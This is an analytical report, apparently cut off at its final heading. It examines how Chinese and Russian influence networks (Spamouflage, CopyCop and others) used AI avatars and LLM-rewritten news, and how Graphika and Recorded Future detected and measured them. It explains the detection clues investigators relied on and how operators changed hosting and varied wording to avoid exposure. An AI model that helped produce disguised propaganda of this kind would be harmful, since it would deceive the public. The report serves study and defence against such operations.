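# Graphika and Recorded Future on AI-generated content in Chinese and Russian influence networks

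## The two firms and how they measure an influence network

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it by this deception, whether or not the message is true, so a government that spreads accurate news through fake local newspapers is running an influence operation. Some operators want to persuade people. Others want to rouse people who already agree with them, or to crowd an awkward story out of people's feeds, which doesn't require anyone to believe the posts. Operations typically use invented personas, fake news outlets and accounts that repost their material. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed on social media as Black Americans and as conservative activists. By early 2023 Meta and Twitter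 had removed well over a hundred operations, from dozens of countries.

Two commercial research firms, Graphika and Recorded Future, did much to shape what people believe about AI in Chinese and Russian influence networks. In 2023 Graphika described AI-generated news anchors in a pro-Chinese network. In 2024 Recorded Future described a Russia-linked network that rewrote news articles with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write, translate and rewrite text on instruction. Both firms study such networks from the outside and sell services to organizations that worry about them.

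### Graphika and Spamouflage

Graphika maps communities on social media. Its founder, John Kelly, had studied how to sort the fast-growing blogs of the time into clusters, using machine learning and graph analysis (the mathematics of who is connected to whom). His research became a company in 2013, according to Graphika's *Our Story*. *Our Story* lists Stanford and Cornell among the firm's research partners and names no parent company.

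Graphika's analysts collect public posts from social platforms, forums, blogs and video sites and map which accounts interact with which. Suppose two hundred accounts share the same video in one afternoon. The map may show that they mostly repost each other and have almost no ties to anyone else, as fake accounts often do, even though the number of shares makes the video look popular. *How It Works* rules out using private accounts or direct messages, so the analysts don't see what happens in closed groups.

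Graphika's customers pay for this monitoring. In 2023 the firm named Fortune 500 companies, Silicon Valley, human rights organizations and universities as its partners. By September 2026, when it published *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, its website listed scam detection, brand management and geopolitical risk monitoring, with separate pages for banks, retailers, technology platforms, and government and defense. An undated company profile on the job site Hired lists Meta and the U.S. Air Force as customers. The profile is weak evidence, but if it is right, Graphika has worked for Meta, whose platforms it investigates.

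Graphika has tracked the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage, which other researchers call Dragonbridge, since 2019. The network uses accounts that are probably fake or hijacked to flood large and small platforms with identical videos, images and posts. *Cheap Tricks*, a later Graphika study (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), recounts that Meta attributed the network in 2023 to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". In that wording, Meta does not name an agency.

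Before late 2022, a typical Spamouflage video ran for one and a half to three minutes and combined stock images and news footage with a robotic English voice-over that promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. Graphika exposed the network several times in those years, and it kept coming back, but Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023) describes a long-standing failure to make political content that real users respond to. AI played a small part before the AI news anchors appeared. Until then, the AI-made or manipulated media that Graphika had seen in any influence operation consisted of still portraits of people who do not exist and misleadingly edited videos.

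### Recorded Future and CopyCop

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which is information about hackers, fraudsters and other adversaries. According to GovCon Wire's *Mastercard Closes Recorded Future Acquisition*, the firm was founded in 2009 and serves more than 1,900 businesses and government organizations in 75 countries. Mastercard agreed to buy it for $2.65 billion in September 2024, and Mastercard (2024) announced the completed purchase on December 20. Mastercard (2026) still described Recorded Future as "a Mastercard company" on November 27, 2026, so everything the firm has published on Russian propaganda since the end of 2024 comes from a subsidiary of a payments group.

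Recorded Future's research division, Insikt Group, wrote the reports. Its analysts come largely from government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence agencies. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the division introduced the name CopyCop for a Russia-linked network of fake news websites filled largely with AI-rewritten articles.

Graphika starts from accounts, while Insikt Group starts from a website's technical infrastructure. Every site needs a domain name, a server and a certificate (the file that lets a browser open an encrypted connection), and each of these leaves public traces. In the CopyCop case, one certificate covered a new website, an address used for tracking visitors, and DCWeekly, a site that researchers already knew as a disinformation outlet. The tracking address ran Matomo, free software that measures website traffic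 and assigns a number to each site it tracks. Insikt Group tried a series of numbers, and the server accepted only one to twelve, so the operators were probably tracking twelve sites. Most of the network sat behind Cloudflare, a service that hides the location of a website's server, but the analysts traced part of the network to a server in Russia. They also checked the sites' content for near-identical headlines and for images copied from other outlets.

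Evidence of this sort is good for showing that a group of websites has one owner, but much weaker for showing who directs that owner. Insikt Group therefore judged common ownership "almost certain" and support or oversight from the Russian government only "a realistic possibility".

Recorded Future also uses its reports to sell its products. The 2024 CopyCop report ends with four recommendations. Two are general advice, to teach audiences how to spot AI-generated articles and to monitor outlets that plagiarize the news. The other two are to use Recorded Future products: its Intelligence Cloud and AI tools for following the network's stories, and its Brand Intelligence service for finding websites that imitate a media company's address. Graphika's 2023 report recommends no product, though it closes with a description of the firm and a contact address, and Graphika gains just as much when clients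 take the threat seriously.

None of this makes the findings false. The CopyCop report lists the domains, the server address and the certificates, so a skeptic with some technical skill can look them up. Readers can't check Recorded Future's forecast that other networks will copy CopyCop in the same way, and the firm would profit from the fear it could cause. Numbers that make the threat look small are easier to trust. Graphika included the tiny audience of the Spamouflage videos in its key findings, which a firm bent on alarming its customers would have left out.

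### What outsiders can count

Nearly all the figures in both firms' work come from the counters that social platforms display next to most posts. Views show how often a platform served a video or post, and engagement consists of likes, comments and reposts. A network can get many views but little engagement from real users. Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in 2023, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, it still failed to gain organic engagement, meaning engagement from real users outside the operation.

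Organic engagement is hard to measure because a like from a fake account counts the same as a like from a real person, and operators generate some of the engagement themselves. Spamouflage, for example, relies on its own fake personas to repost its videos. Investigators can only estimate how much engagement is organic by looking at who the commenters are and whether they behave like people. Views are even harder to assess because viewers aren't identified. Low numbers are therefore easier to interpret than high ones, since they limit how large the real audience could be. A video with 200 views on a platform was watched by at most 200 people there, however many of the views were fake.

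Websites are even harder to measure because they have no public visitor counter. CopyCop's operators kept their visitor statistics in Matomo. Insikt Group could work out how many sites the software tracked, but the statistics were behind a login page. Outsiders therefore mostly see what happens when someone shares a link on social media, and they miss readers who reach the sites in other ways.

Graphika advertises its maps as an improvement on tools that "track followers, impressions, and engagement metrics". In its research on AI-assisted campaigns, though, the firm has little choice but to judge reach largely by publicly visible engagement.

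Even perfect counts would not show whether anyone changed their mind. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares "inadequate proxy measures of social influence", and Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, writes that effects remain hard to measure after investigators have exposed an operation. Occasionally the effect is clear. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to call a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston, and neither would have happened without it. More often the evidence is unclear. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the U.S. government had made HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed it. But it is impossible to tell from that figure how many got the idea from Soviet propaganda and how many had other reasons to distrust the government.

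Studies with a comparison group have sometimes found almost no effect. Christopher Bail and colleagues compared American Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes or behavior on Twitter. A 2021 Carnegie Endowment review found strong evidence that long mass-media campaigns change beliefs, but it judged the research as a whole "limited and scattered", in the words of the Social Science Research Council's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*.

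The operators may not know either. Intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the results of their operations to impress their superiors, so a leaked document in which Russian operators boast to the Kremlin about their reach is poor evidence of their actual reach.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, Graphika's director of investigations in 2020, proposed a way around part of this problem. In the University of Michigan's online lesson *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Nimmo explains why engagement statistics are a flawed measure and suggests asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, uses the same questions to sort stories into six categories. An analyst can apply the scale as soon as a story appears, using only what outsiders can see. The right-hand column below follows an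 invented story in which a mayor has secretly sold the town's reservoir to a foreign company.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | The reservoir story |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake accounts post it in a Facebook group of the mayor's opponents, and it stays there |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same opponents also pass it around on Telegram and X |
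| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Anglers, parents' groups and environmentalists share it on all three |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper reports the sale as fact |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament repeats it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The town council freezes the water budget over a sale that never took place |

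The categories measure how far content spreads from its starting point, not how many people see it. A video with a million views inside one community on one platform stays in Category One, while a story that a little-read newspaper picks up can reach Category Four. The top category also mixes different kinds of criteria, since a call for violence is enough to put an operation there even if no one acts on it.

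*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, finds that the scale works well for operations meant to go viral but poorly for others. Its example of the latter is a service that Anthropic reported in April 2025, whose operators used Anthropic's AI model Claude to run fake personas that promoted clients' political views. Such personas try to win a community's trust, and one that succeeds could influence that community for years without the operation leaving Category One.

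### The forecast of January 2023

Shortly before Graphika reported on the AI news anchors, Goldstein and colleagues described in detail what they expected AI to do for propagandists. They came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, and they drew on a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. They wrote that small budgets, clumsy writing and early discovery limited existing operations, and that language models could ease all three constraints.

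They expected propaganda to become cheaper to produce, which would draw in new actors and give an edge to propaganda-for-hire firms that automated their writing. They also expected larger campaigns, since operators who no longer needed a writer for every post could publish far more posts. Those operators could also afford tactics that used to be too expensive, such as tailoring messages to narrow audiences.

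The third expectation was that content would become more persuasive. Propagandists often write in a language they haven't mastered for people whose culture they don't know well, and a misused idiom can give them away. A model would write more like a native speaker. It would also word each post differently, which would make operations harder to catch, because investigators frequently find them by spotting the same text on many accounts.

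Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists but much less confident about how. They called the exercise "inherently speculative" and considered only text. Their forecast therefore covers CopyCop's rewritten articles but applies less directly to Spamouflage's video presenters.

Some of the predictions are easier for an outsider to check than others. The price of an AI tool is usually public, and anyone with patience can count websites and articles. Persuasion is harder to check. Whether real users respond to the content is only a rough test, because a post may get no response if nobody found it convincing or if hardly anybody saw it.

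## Graphika on Spamouflage: AI news anchors in 2023 and what followed

### The Wolf News videos

In late 2022, Graphika found Spamouflage accounts posting two videos on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with the logo of "Wolf News", an outlet that probably does not exist. The videos had the network's usual stock footage and robotic English, but news anchors now presented them. In one, a man criticized the U.S. government's response to gun violence as "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". In the other, a woman argued that global economic recovery depended on cooperation between China and the United States.

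The analysts first took the anchors for real people, probably paid actors. They had seen something similar in 2021, when an unconnected operation in Pakistan paid commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. They then ran a reverse image search and found the same two presenters in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish that had nothing to do with China. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the male anchor introduced himself as Mr. Cruise and said he was an avatar.

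All of these videos came from Synthesia, a British company whose customers choose an AI avatar and type in a script for it to speak. Its website listed the woman as "Anna" and the man as "Jason". In the Wolf News video the man had called himself Alex, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023).

Subscriptions to Synthesia started at $30 a month, and making a video took minutes. Synthesia banned political content and promised to screen every video before releasing it to the customer, which should have kept Wolf News out. Graphika does not explain how the two videos got through. Its analysts concluded that the operators had almost certainly bought a commercial service instead of building their own technology, and that other propagandists would also use whatever tools were easiest to get.

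Within weeks, unidentified people were using the same tools to make videos aimed at online discussions in Burkina Faso. Graphika presented this as other actors adopting the same tactics. That may be right, but the people who made the videos could have found Synthesia's website and had the idea without seeing Wolf News.

According to Hong Kong Free Press, Graphika vice president Jack Stubbs told the news agency AFP that the firm had never seen a state-aligned operation use AI video of an invented person for political deception. Graphika warned that commercial AI would let operators make "increasingly high-quality deceptive content at greater scale and speed", but it reported that none of the videos had passed 300 views.

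The warning was about the future, so the low view count doesn't refute it. Still, Graphika's findings supported the part about speed and scale much better than the part about quality. A $30 subscription makes videos cheaper to produce. The avatars were good enough to fool professional analysts at first, but their scripts were full of grammatical errors.

The bad grammar would be easy to fix. Graphika pointed out that a language model could write the avatar's script, and ChatGPT had been released two months earlier. Finding viewers was harder, because Spamouflage depended on its own fake accounts to spread the videos, and a realistic face and correct English don't give those accounts an audience. Graphika's analysts called AI one tool among many, "not a magic cure-all". The videos would reach Category Two at most on the Breakout Scale, and only because the operators had posted them on several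 platforms.

### Fake American voters in 2024

Before the 2024 U.S. presidential election, Spamouflage's operators posed as U.S. citizens or activists fed up with American politics. Graphika identified 15 such accounts on X and one on TikTok in *The #Americans* (2024). The operators attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and posted about gun control, homelessness and the war in Gaza. Some of the material was almost certainly AI-generated.

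The operators were careless about hiding their identities. One account, which supposedly belonged to a journalism student with "no home in America", posted a note in Chinese about a utility bill and later deleted it. Another persona, an anti-war activist, founded a community on X called "NO WAR", and 11 of its 25 members were among the 15 accounts Graphika was investigating.

Graphika wrote that Spamouflage had become "more aggressive" in its attempts to influence U.S. politics and would very likely experiment further with generative AI. It also found that the accounts had gained little traction in real communities discussing the election.

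One persona did find viewers. It first appeared on X as Harlan, a military veteran in New York, then became a 29-year-old Trump supporter and finally a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida. By then it was called Harlan Report and also had a TikTok account that posed as a conservative news outlet. In July 2024 the TikTok account posted a video mocking Biden that got 1.5 million views. TikTok later banned the account, according to *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say*, a 2024 Reuters story.

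AI doesn't seem to explain the success. Harlan Report's videos were typically footage from real American news outlets with a short caption in capital letters across the top, which anyone can make with ordinary editing software. The AI that Graphika found was in the persona's old profile picture on X, which was likely AI-generated and had also appeared in a Spamouflage video about Biden. That picture helped connect Harlan to the network, so if anything AI made the persona easier to expose.

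The video's subject may better explain its 1.5 million views. Biden gave up his candidacy that month after weeks of argument about his age, and many people wanted to watch videos mocking him. Graphika doesn't say how many of the views came from Americans, or even from real people. It also doesn't report that any newspaper or politician picked up the video, so the video would rank low on the Breakout Scale despite its views.

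### More content in 2025, but few real users

Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* (August 2025) describes a different Chinese network that used AI much more heavily. The report covers 11 website domains and 16 social media accounts that recycled English-language articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The ten active sites carried AI-written summaries and translations in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, with the same publication times as the originals. The operators apparently also used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for logos, and left a prompt in one site's code that mentioned "children aged 8-16".

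They hid the source badly. Every article ended with a link to the CGTN original, and some pictures still had CGTN's logo. Several of the network's Facebook pages ran ads, yet most posts got almost no response. One page's early posts received thousands of likes, but within weeks each new post was getting a single like, which suggests the operators had paid for the earlier likes. Graphika judged that the operators were very likely in China but could not identify them, and it did not attribute the network to Spamouflage.

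Three months later, in *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine case studies of AI-assisted operations that Graphika or other researchers had already published. These included Spamouflage, Shadow Play, Falsos Amigos, several Russian operations and a set of YouTube channels that used AI imitations of celebrities to praise India. They found that AI had made campaigns larger and faster to produce, but the content stayed poor and few real users responded. Typical flaws included bad grammar, stiff presenters whose lips did not match their words, and profile pictures that still carried an AI company's watermark.

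Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that researchers' expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations, including those in the January 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues, had been "largely overstated". The same is true of Graphika's own warning about "increasingly high-quality" content, published a month after that forecast. Predictions about cost and scale have held up much better than those about quality.

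The choice of cases limits this conclusion. *Cheap Tricks* covers only operations that investigators caught, and sloppy operations are easier to catch. An operator who used AI well, with varied wording and believable personas, might never appear in a published case study. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discuss leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claims to use AI to profile individual users and write messages tailored to them. They had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. This is some reason to doubt GoLaxy's claims, but one would also be unusually hard to detect.

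For *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026), the contractor Two Six Technologies searched for hidden accounts directly. It trained machine-learning models to recognize pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X and applied them to data from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to publish more of them. This contradicts *Cheap Tricks* on both quality and volume, at least for X, though better posts don't necessarily find more readers. The two results may still be compatible, because much of the mass production described in *Cheap Tricks* took place on websites and YouTube.

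### Why 120 million views can mislead

Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, is the strongest counterexample in *Cheap Tricks* to the view that AI propaganda goes unseen. By 2023, its channels had published more than 4,500 video essays with AI voice-overs, stock footage and AI-made preview images. The videos had 120 million views in total, an average of about 27,000 each, which is roughly ninety times the most that any Wolf News video could have had.

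The avatars can hardly explain the difference. Shadow Play also used one from Synthesia, according to The Conversation's *An AI-driven influence operation is spreading pro-China propaganda across YouTube* (2023). Shadow Play differed in its distribution. Its channels promoted each other's videos and exploited YouTube's recommendation system, which suggests videos to people who never searched for them.

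The view counts don't show who was watching, and the comments gave little sign of real viewers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that some videos had no comments, and that the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Similarly, the channels with imitation celebrities had rising view counts but few likes, comments or reposts.

Many people watch videos without commenting, so real viewers could account for a large or small share of the 120 million views. Shadow Play therefore doesn't show that AI propaganda reached a mass audience, but it isn't a clear failure like Wolf News.

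### Spamouflage in 2026

Spamouflage kept using AI in 2026. That spring, the Tibetan government-in-exile, based in India, held elections. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) reports that Spamouflage accounts on the blogging site Tumblr published AI-generated articles about the candidates in English and Tibetan at the same time. *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports another 90 profiles on Facebook and 13 on Instagram.

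Some of those Facebook profiles had attacked the same Tibetan leader, Penpa Tsering, in July 2022, before the operators had good AI image tools. The pictures were much better in 2026, but virtually none of the posts attracted organic engagement. Fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times, and no real user visibly reacted to it. DFRLab found one post that started a lively discussion in a Tibetan group. It suggested that the rest may have failed because the operators used ordinary personal profiles and had no established pages with followers. If so, better pictures would not have helped much.

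Spamouflage had the same problem when it borrowed someone else's video. In April 2026, 68 accounts and channels on six platforms shared an AI-generated clip that shows the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as an alien parasite taking control of Donald Trump. Graphika's *#PuppetMaster* (2026) traces the clip to an Instagram account that specializes in AI videos. The posts received almost no engagement except on Facebook, where the likes and comments came from 15 more fake accounts. Three of these displayed the logo of a shop in Bangladesh that sells Facebook accounts, and a connected website offered four new accounts for 25 cents. Spamouflage could get the video and a fake audience for almost nothing, but it still lacked real viewers.

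Operators can get around this by buying or hijacking an account that already has followers. On October 30, 2026, days before the U.S. midterm elections, Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2* described Spamouflage-linked activity on X that again included fake American voters. One account, with more than 200,000 followers, had once covered Philippine culture. It had been silent from 2022 to 2024 and now posted pro-China and divisive American political content. Graphika couldn't tell whether the operators had stolen it or bought it. People who followed the account for Philippine culture are an unlikely audience for arguments about American elections.

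Most engagement still came from inside the network, but the account SpeedySMM, which had 13,700 followers, also regularly drew responses from real users. Graphika's published findings on the midterms mention only one AI-generated video. The operators gave themselves away by using punctuation marks typical of a Chinese-language keyboard.

Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". But he thought the network was more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora and silencing views that Beijing dislikes, ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied that China interferes in U.S. elections.

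Public engagement is a poor measure of harassment, which can work even if only its target sees it. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) reports that in June and July 2026, Spamouflage accounts spread altered flyers and false information about events critical of the Chinese Communist Party, including protests by Tibetan and Uyghur groups. Engagement is a poor measure of this tactic too, because a flyer with the wrong details can do damage without getting any likes if it keeps twenty people away from a small protest.

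### AI pundits who did find viewers

Graphika's July 2026 report *Pundit by Prompt* describes a case in which AI presenters clearly attracted real interest. Sadek and Turner (2026) identified more than 300 accounts, channels and other assets, mostly on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X. About half used a recurring cast of invented AI experts who commented on world affairs, finance, gold and silver. More than 140 YouTube channels instead used deepfakes of real people, such as the television host Rachel Maddow and the retired colonel Douglas Macgregor.

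These channels gained views and subscribers, and some subscribers commented and asked the pundits questions, even though most of the YouTube videos had a label disclosing the use of AI. One invented expert appeared on 154 channels and became so familiar that social media users turned the character into a meme. An AI presenter therefore does not by itself drive viewers away, and Spamouflage's failure to find an audience must have other causes.

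It is much less clear whether the channels belong to an influence operation. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels worked together, although shared characters and video templates suggested common production tools. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but criticism of the West and praise for China recurred. That slant could come from a hidden sponsor, or from people who want advertising money and have noticed which videos get clicks. Sadek and Turner saw signs that profit was a motive for at least some of the channels.

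Such a business can be very large without any state behind it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that automated nearly everything, from scripts and narration to preview images. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained the language model's suggestions for further edits. Operators like these can drop any subject that doesn't attract viewers, while Spamouflage has to keep promoting the Chinese government's positions regardless of demand. This may partly explain why similar tools have brought it so few viewers.

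## Recorded Future's 2024 reports on CopyCop

### DCWeekly and John Mark Dougan

CopyCop grew out of DCWeekly, a website that posed as a conservative newspaper in Washington, D.C. Linvill and Warren, two researchers at Clemson University, exposed the site in *Infektion's Evolution* in December 2023, five months before Recorded Future's first report on CopyCop. They found that DCWeekly claimed to have begun as a print weekly that never existed, and that the website's seventeen reporters appeared to be invented. When the site relaunched in April 2021, it shared a server address with John Mark Dougan's personal website and with sites that marketed his books.

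Dougan is a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016, after the FBI raided his home. He denies working for the Kremlin, but his account of the websites has changed. In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, Sadeghi (2024) recounts asking him about DCWeekly for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. He denied any connection to it. *Spate of mock news sites with Russian ties pop up in US*, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's reprint of a March 2024 New York Times article, reports that newer sites such as the Miami Chronicle had by then joined DCWeekly. Recorded Future notes that Dougan, in a published reply, said he owned the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

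The Miami Chronicle would fit the definition of an influence operation even if Dougan was acting alone, because it concealed that its owner was in Moscow by claiming to have covered Florida since 1937.

### How a news story became a CopyCop article

These sites mostly published ordinary news that the operators had taken from other outlets and rewritten. The operators mixed in a few invented stories meant to damage a particular person or government, which Recorded Future calls targeted content. Sadeghi quotes a 2016 social media post in which Dougan explained the combination: "A fake-news site is nothing without real news."

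DCWeekly started without AI. For more than a year it copied about 400 articles a week, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and automatically replaced the outlets' web addresses with its own. As a result, some articles named "Jim Hoft, the founder of DCWeekly", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit. Anyone could find the original of a copied article by searching for one of its sentences.

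On September 20, 2023, the operators began using an LLM to rewrite Fox News stories, more than a hundred a day. The wording no longer matched anything online, but the pictures were the same as Fox's, which helped Linvill and Warren recognize the stories. The site had published in bulk before the switch, so the LLM mainly disguised the source and added a political slant. It also seems to have helped choose the stories, since three articles ended with a note explaining why the story had scored 75 for importance.

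By early 2024 a whole network worked this way. On March 16, the Russian news site Gazeta.ru ran a story about the American magazine The National Interest and its view that outdated NATO weapons were failing Ukraine. An LLM translated and summarized the Russian text, and the Miami Chronicle, a supposedly American newspaper, published the summary the same day. The summary ended with a note that it "has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user".

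CopyCop posted new articles on each of its sites about every hour and credited them to invented journalists. Recorded Future judged that at least part of the publishing process was very likely automated.

The operators apparently didn't read the articles before publishing them, because many still contained instructions to the model. More than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics included the same instruction to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favor of working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) reports a French version of the instruction in more than 200 articles on another site, France en Colère ("Angry France"). In some of them, the copied article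 appeared unchanged after the instruction.

The operators also used a standard instruction to sound cynical about the U.S. government and big companies, whatever the story was about. On the first day of large-scale rewriting, a weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee: Profiting off Fear and Misery". Dozens of articles about the war between Israel and Hamas included complaints about big corporations and the pharmaceutical industry.

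These leftovers are unusually good evidence of intent because they contain the operators' own instructions, but they were rare. Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1% of DCWeekly's stories contained any, so most readers would never have seen one. By June 2024 Recorded Future was finding fewer traces of AI on the network's sites, and operators could avoid leaving any by checking the text before publishing.

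### Nineteen thousand articles in total

Recorded Future counted more than 19,000 articles on the network as of March 2024, excluding DCWeekly. Some summaries misreported this total as a monthly rate, including Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* and Detector Media's *How a Russia-linked network of fake news sites is spreading misinformation*. The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024) correctly reports 19,000 articles across 11 websites by the end of March.

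The publishing schedule also makes the monthly figure unlikely. At one article an hour each, the 11 sites would have produced about 8,000 a month, and the operators registered several of them only in the second half of March.

For comparison, The Economist cites former KGB general Oleg Kalugin's boast that the agency placed almost 5,000 articles in foreign and Soviet newspapers in 1981. CopyCop passed that number within months, but on new websites that lacked the established readership of the newspapers the KGB used.

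### How strong the link to Russia was

Recorded Future concluded in the body of its May report that CopyCop was "very likely" operated from Russia, based on evidence including the shared certificates, the Matomo tracking and the Russian server. The report's summary uses the weaker term "likely". Recorded Future considered state support only a realistic possibility.

This caution was sensible, because one would expect Dougan to use a Russian server with or without state help, since he lives in Moscow. Recorded Future also noted that Russian state accounts and Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating real news outlets, had spread CopyCop's stories. This is weaker evidence of state help than it looks, because their operators had reason to share useful stories from any source.

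One website in the network imitated the BBC and attacked Mike Wendling, a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan. This suggests a private motive, since the Russian government had little to gain from it.

The New York Times had gone further in March and linked the sites to remnants of the media empire of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency. The only evidence Recorded Future found for this was that CopyCop promoted a foundation Prigozhin once financed. Sadeghi also looked for proof of Russian funding or control and found none, although she thought it defied logic that Dougan could work as he did without state support. Recorded Future (2025) later named Russian military intelligence as a supporter of the network.

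### The May warning and the engagement behind it

In its May report, Recorded Future wrote that CopyCop's operators had likely demonstrated the "viability of AI-generated disinformation at scale", citing recent growth in social media engagement with their content. It expected other influence operations to follow the same model if that growth continued.

However, the engagement had gone to targeted content, which the same report describes as human-produced. In April 2024 the London Crier, one of the network's fake British newspapers, claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought King Charles's former residence Highgrove House for £20 million. One post about the story got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours, and Russia's embassy in South Africa also shared it. Sadeghi found 7,300 articles and posts about the claim within six days, with 1.3 million views. Some of those views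 may be fake, but Recorded Future names no rewritten news article that came close to these numbers.

Dougan seems to have known about the Highgrove story in advance. On March 31, before it appeared, he told Sadeghi to wait until she heard that the house "was sold to Zelensky". The supposed source, former royal butler Grant Harrold, told NewsGuard he had never made any such statement.

The rewritten news may have helped the targeted stories by making the sites look real, but the Clemson research gives some reason to doubt that this help was essential. Linvill and Warren traced twelve invented stories that DCWeekly published between August and December 2023. One was that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. The story began with a video of a woman who claimed to have worked at the shop but was actually a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg.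 Small African news sites then reported it, and Russian media cited those sites.

English-language posts on X shared the Cartier story more than 20,000 times. The most prominent post had over a million views and cited The Nation, a Nigerian news site that had listed the story alongside sponsored content. DCWeekly, the operators' own imitation of an American newspaper, had no social media accounts. In this case, the article in an existing outlet spread the story more widely than DCWeekly did.

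Some stories on the same website barely spread. Linvill and Warren counted more than 40,000 English-language posts about the claim that Zelensky secretly owned two yachts, but their minimum estimate was 35 for the claim that the murderer of two Swedish football fans had fought for a Ukrainian unit. Both stories appeared on DCWeekly among the same kind of AI-rewritten news, so the use of AI can't account for the difference.

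U.S. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the yacht story on X in November 2023, which puts it in Category Five of the Breakout Scale. Much of the CopyCop material that did spread was therefore older than the network Recorded Future described in May 2024, and relied on actors and willing influencers.

The label "human-produced" is also Recorded Future's judgment. The company doesn't explain how it distinguished human writing from AI writing, and in June it described the targeted articles more cautiously as "likely human-crafted". A competent LLM could have drafted some of them without detectable signs. Even so, someone had to invent the Highgrove purchase and prepare false evidence for it, which is different work from rewriting a hundred news stories a day.

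### 120 new websites and little response

The operators reacted to the May report within a day. Between May 10 and May 12, they registered nearly all of the 120 new sites covered in Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), published on June 24. Most had names that suited an American election year, such as Red State Report. The operators also moved most of their hosting to the United States and stopped using the analytics tool that had exposed them. These changes made the sites harder to link to Russia, but without the tool the operators no longer had detailed figures on their visitors.

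Recorded Future counted 1,041 invented journalists across the new sites, usually exactly ten on each. Their biographies repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist", a sign that an LLM had written them.

CopyCop rewrote articles quickly. On May 16 The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, published an article about a senator's warning of a terrorist threat at the southern border. Within 24 hours, two CopyCop sites had published versions with different headlines and text. Goldstein and colleagues had expected this kind of varied wording to make operations harder to catch. Recorded Future caught the copies because both sites had kept the article's picture, and its file name still contained the original headline.

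As of early June, Recorded Future had seen "little to no amplification" of CopyCop's AI-generated articles on social media. It expected that networks producing content this way were unlikely to attract significant attention before the U.S. election, and that the AI-generated articles would have less impact on the vote than targeted content.

The June report supports the May warning only if "viability" means that a few people can run more than a hundred websites cheaply. It suggests that the articles do not find an audience, and the May report offered little evidence that they did.

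The new sites were less than a month old when Recorded Future examined them, and few websites are popular at that age. The firm also checked only social media, which doesn't show visits from search engines. The low amplification is therefore good evidence that the articles didn't succeed quickly, but weaker evidence about how they would do by November.

Recorded Future's online summary of the June report gives a more alarming forecast than the full report. The summary describes such networks as "likely to become more prominent" before the election and adds that they may not gain significant attention "initially", but neither quoted phrase appears in the full report.

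### Why the unread articles might still matter

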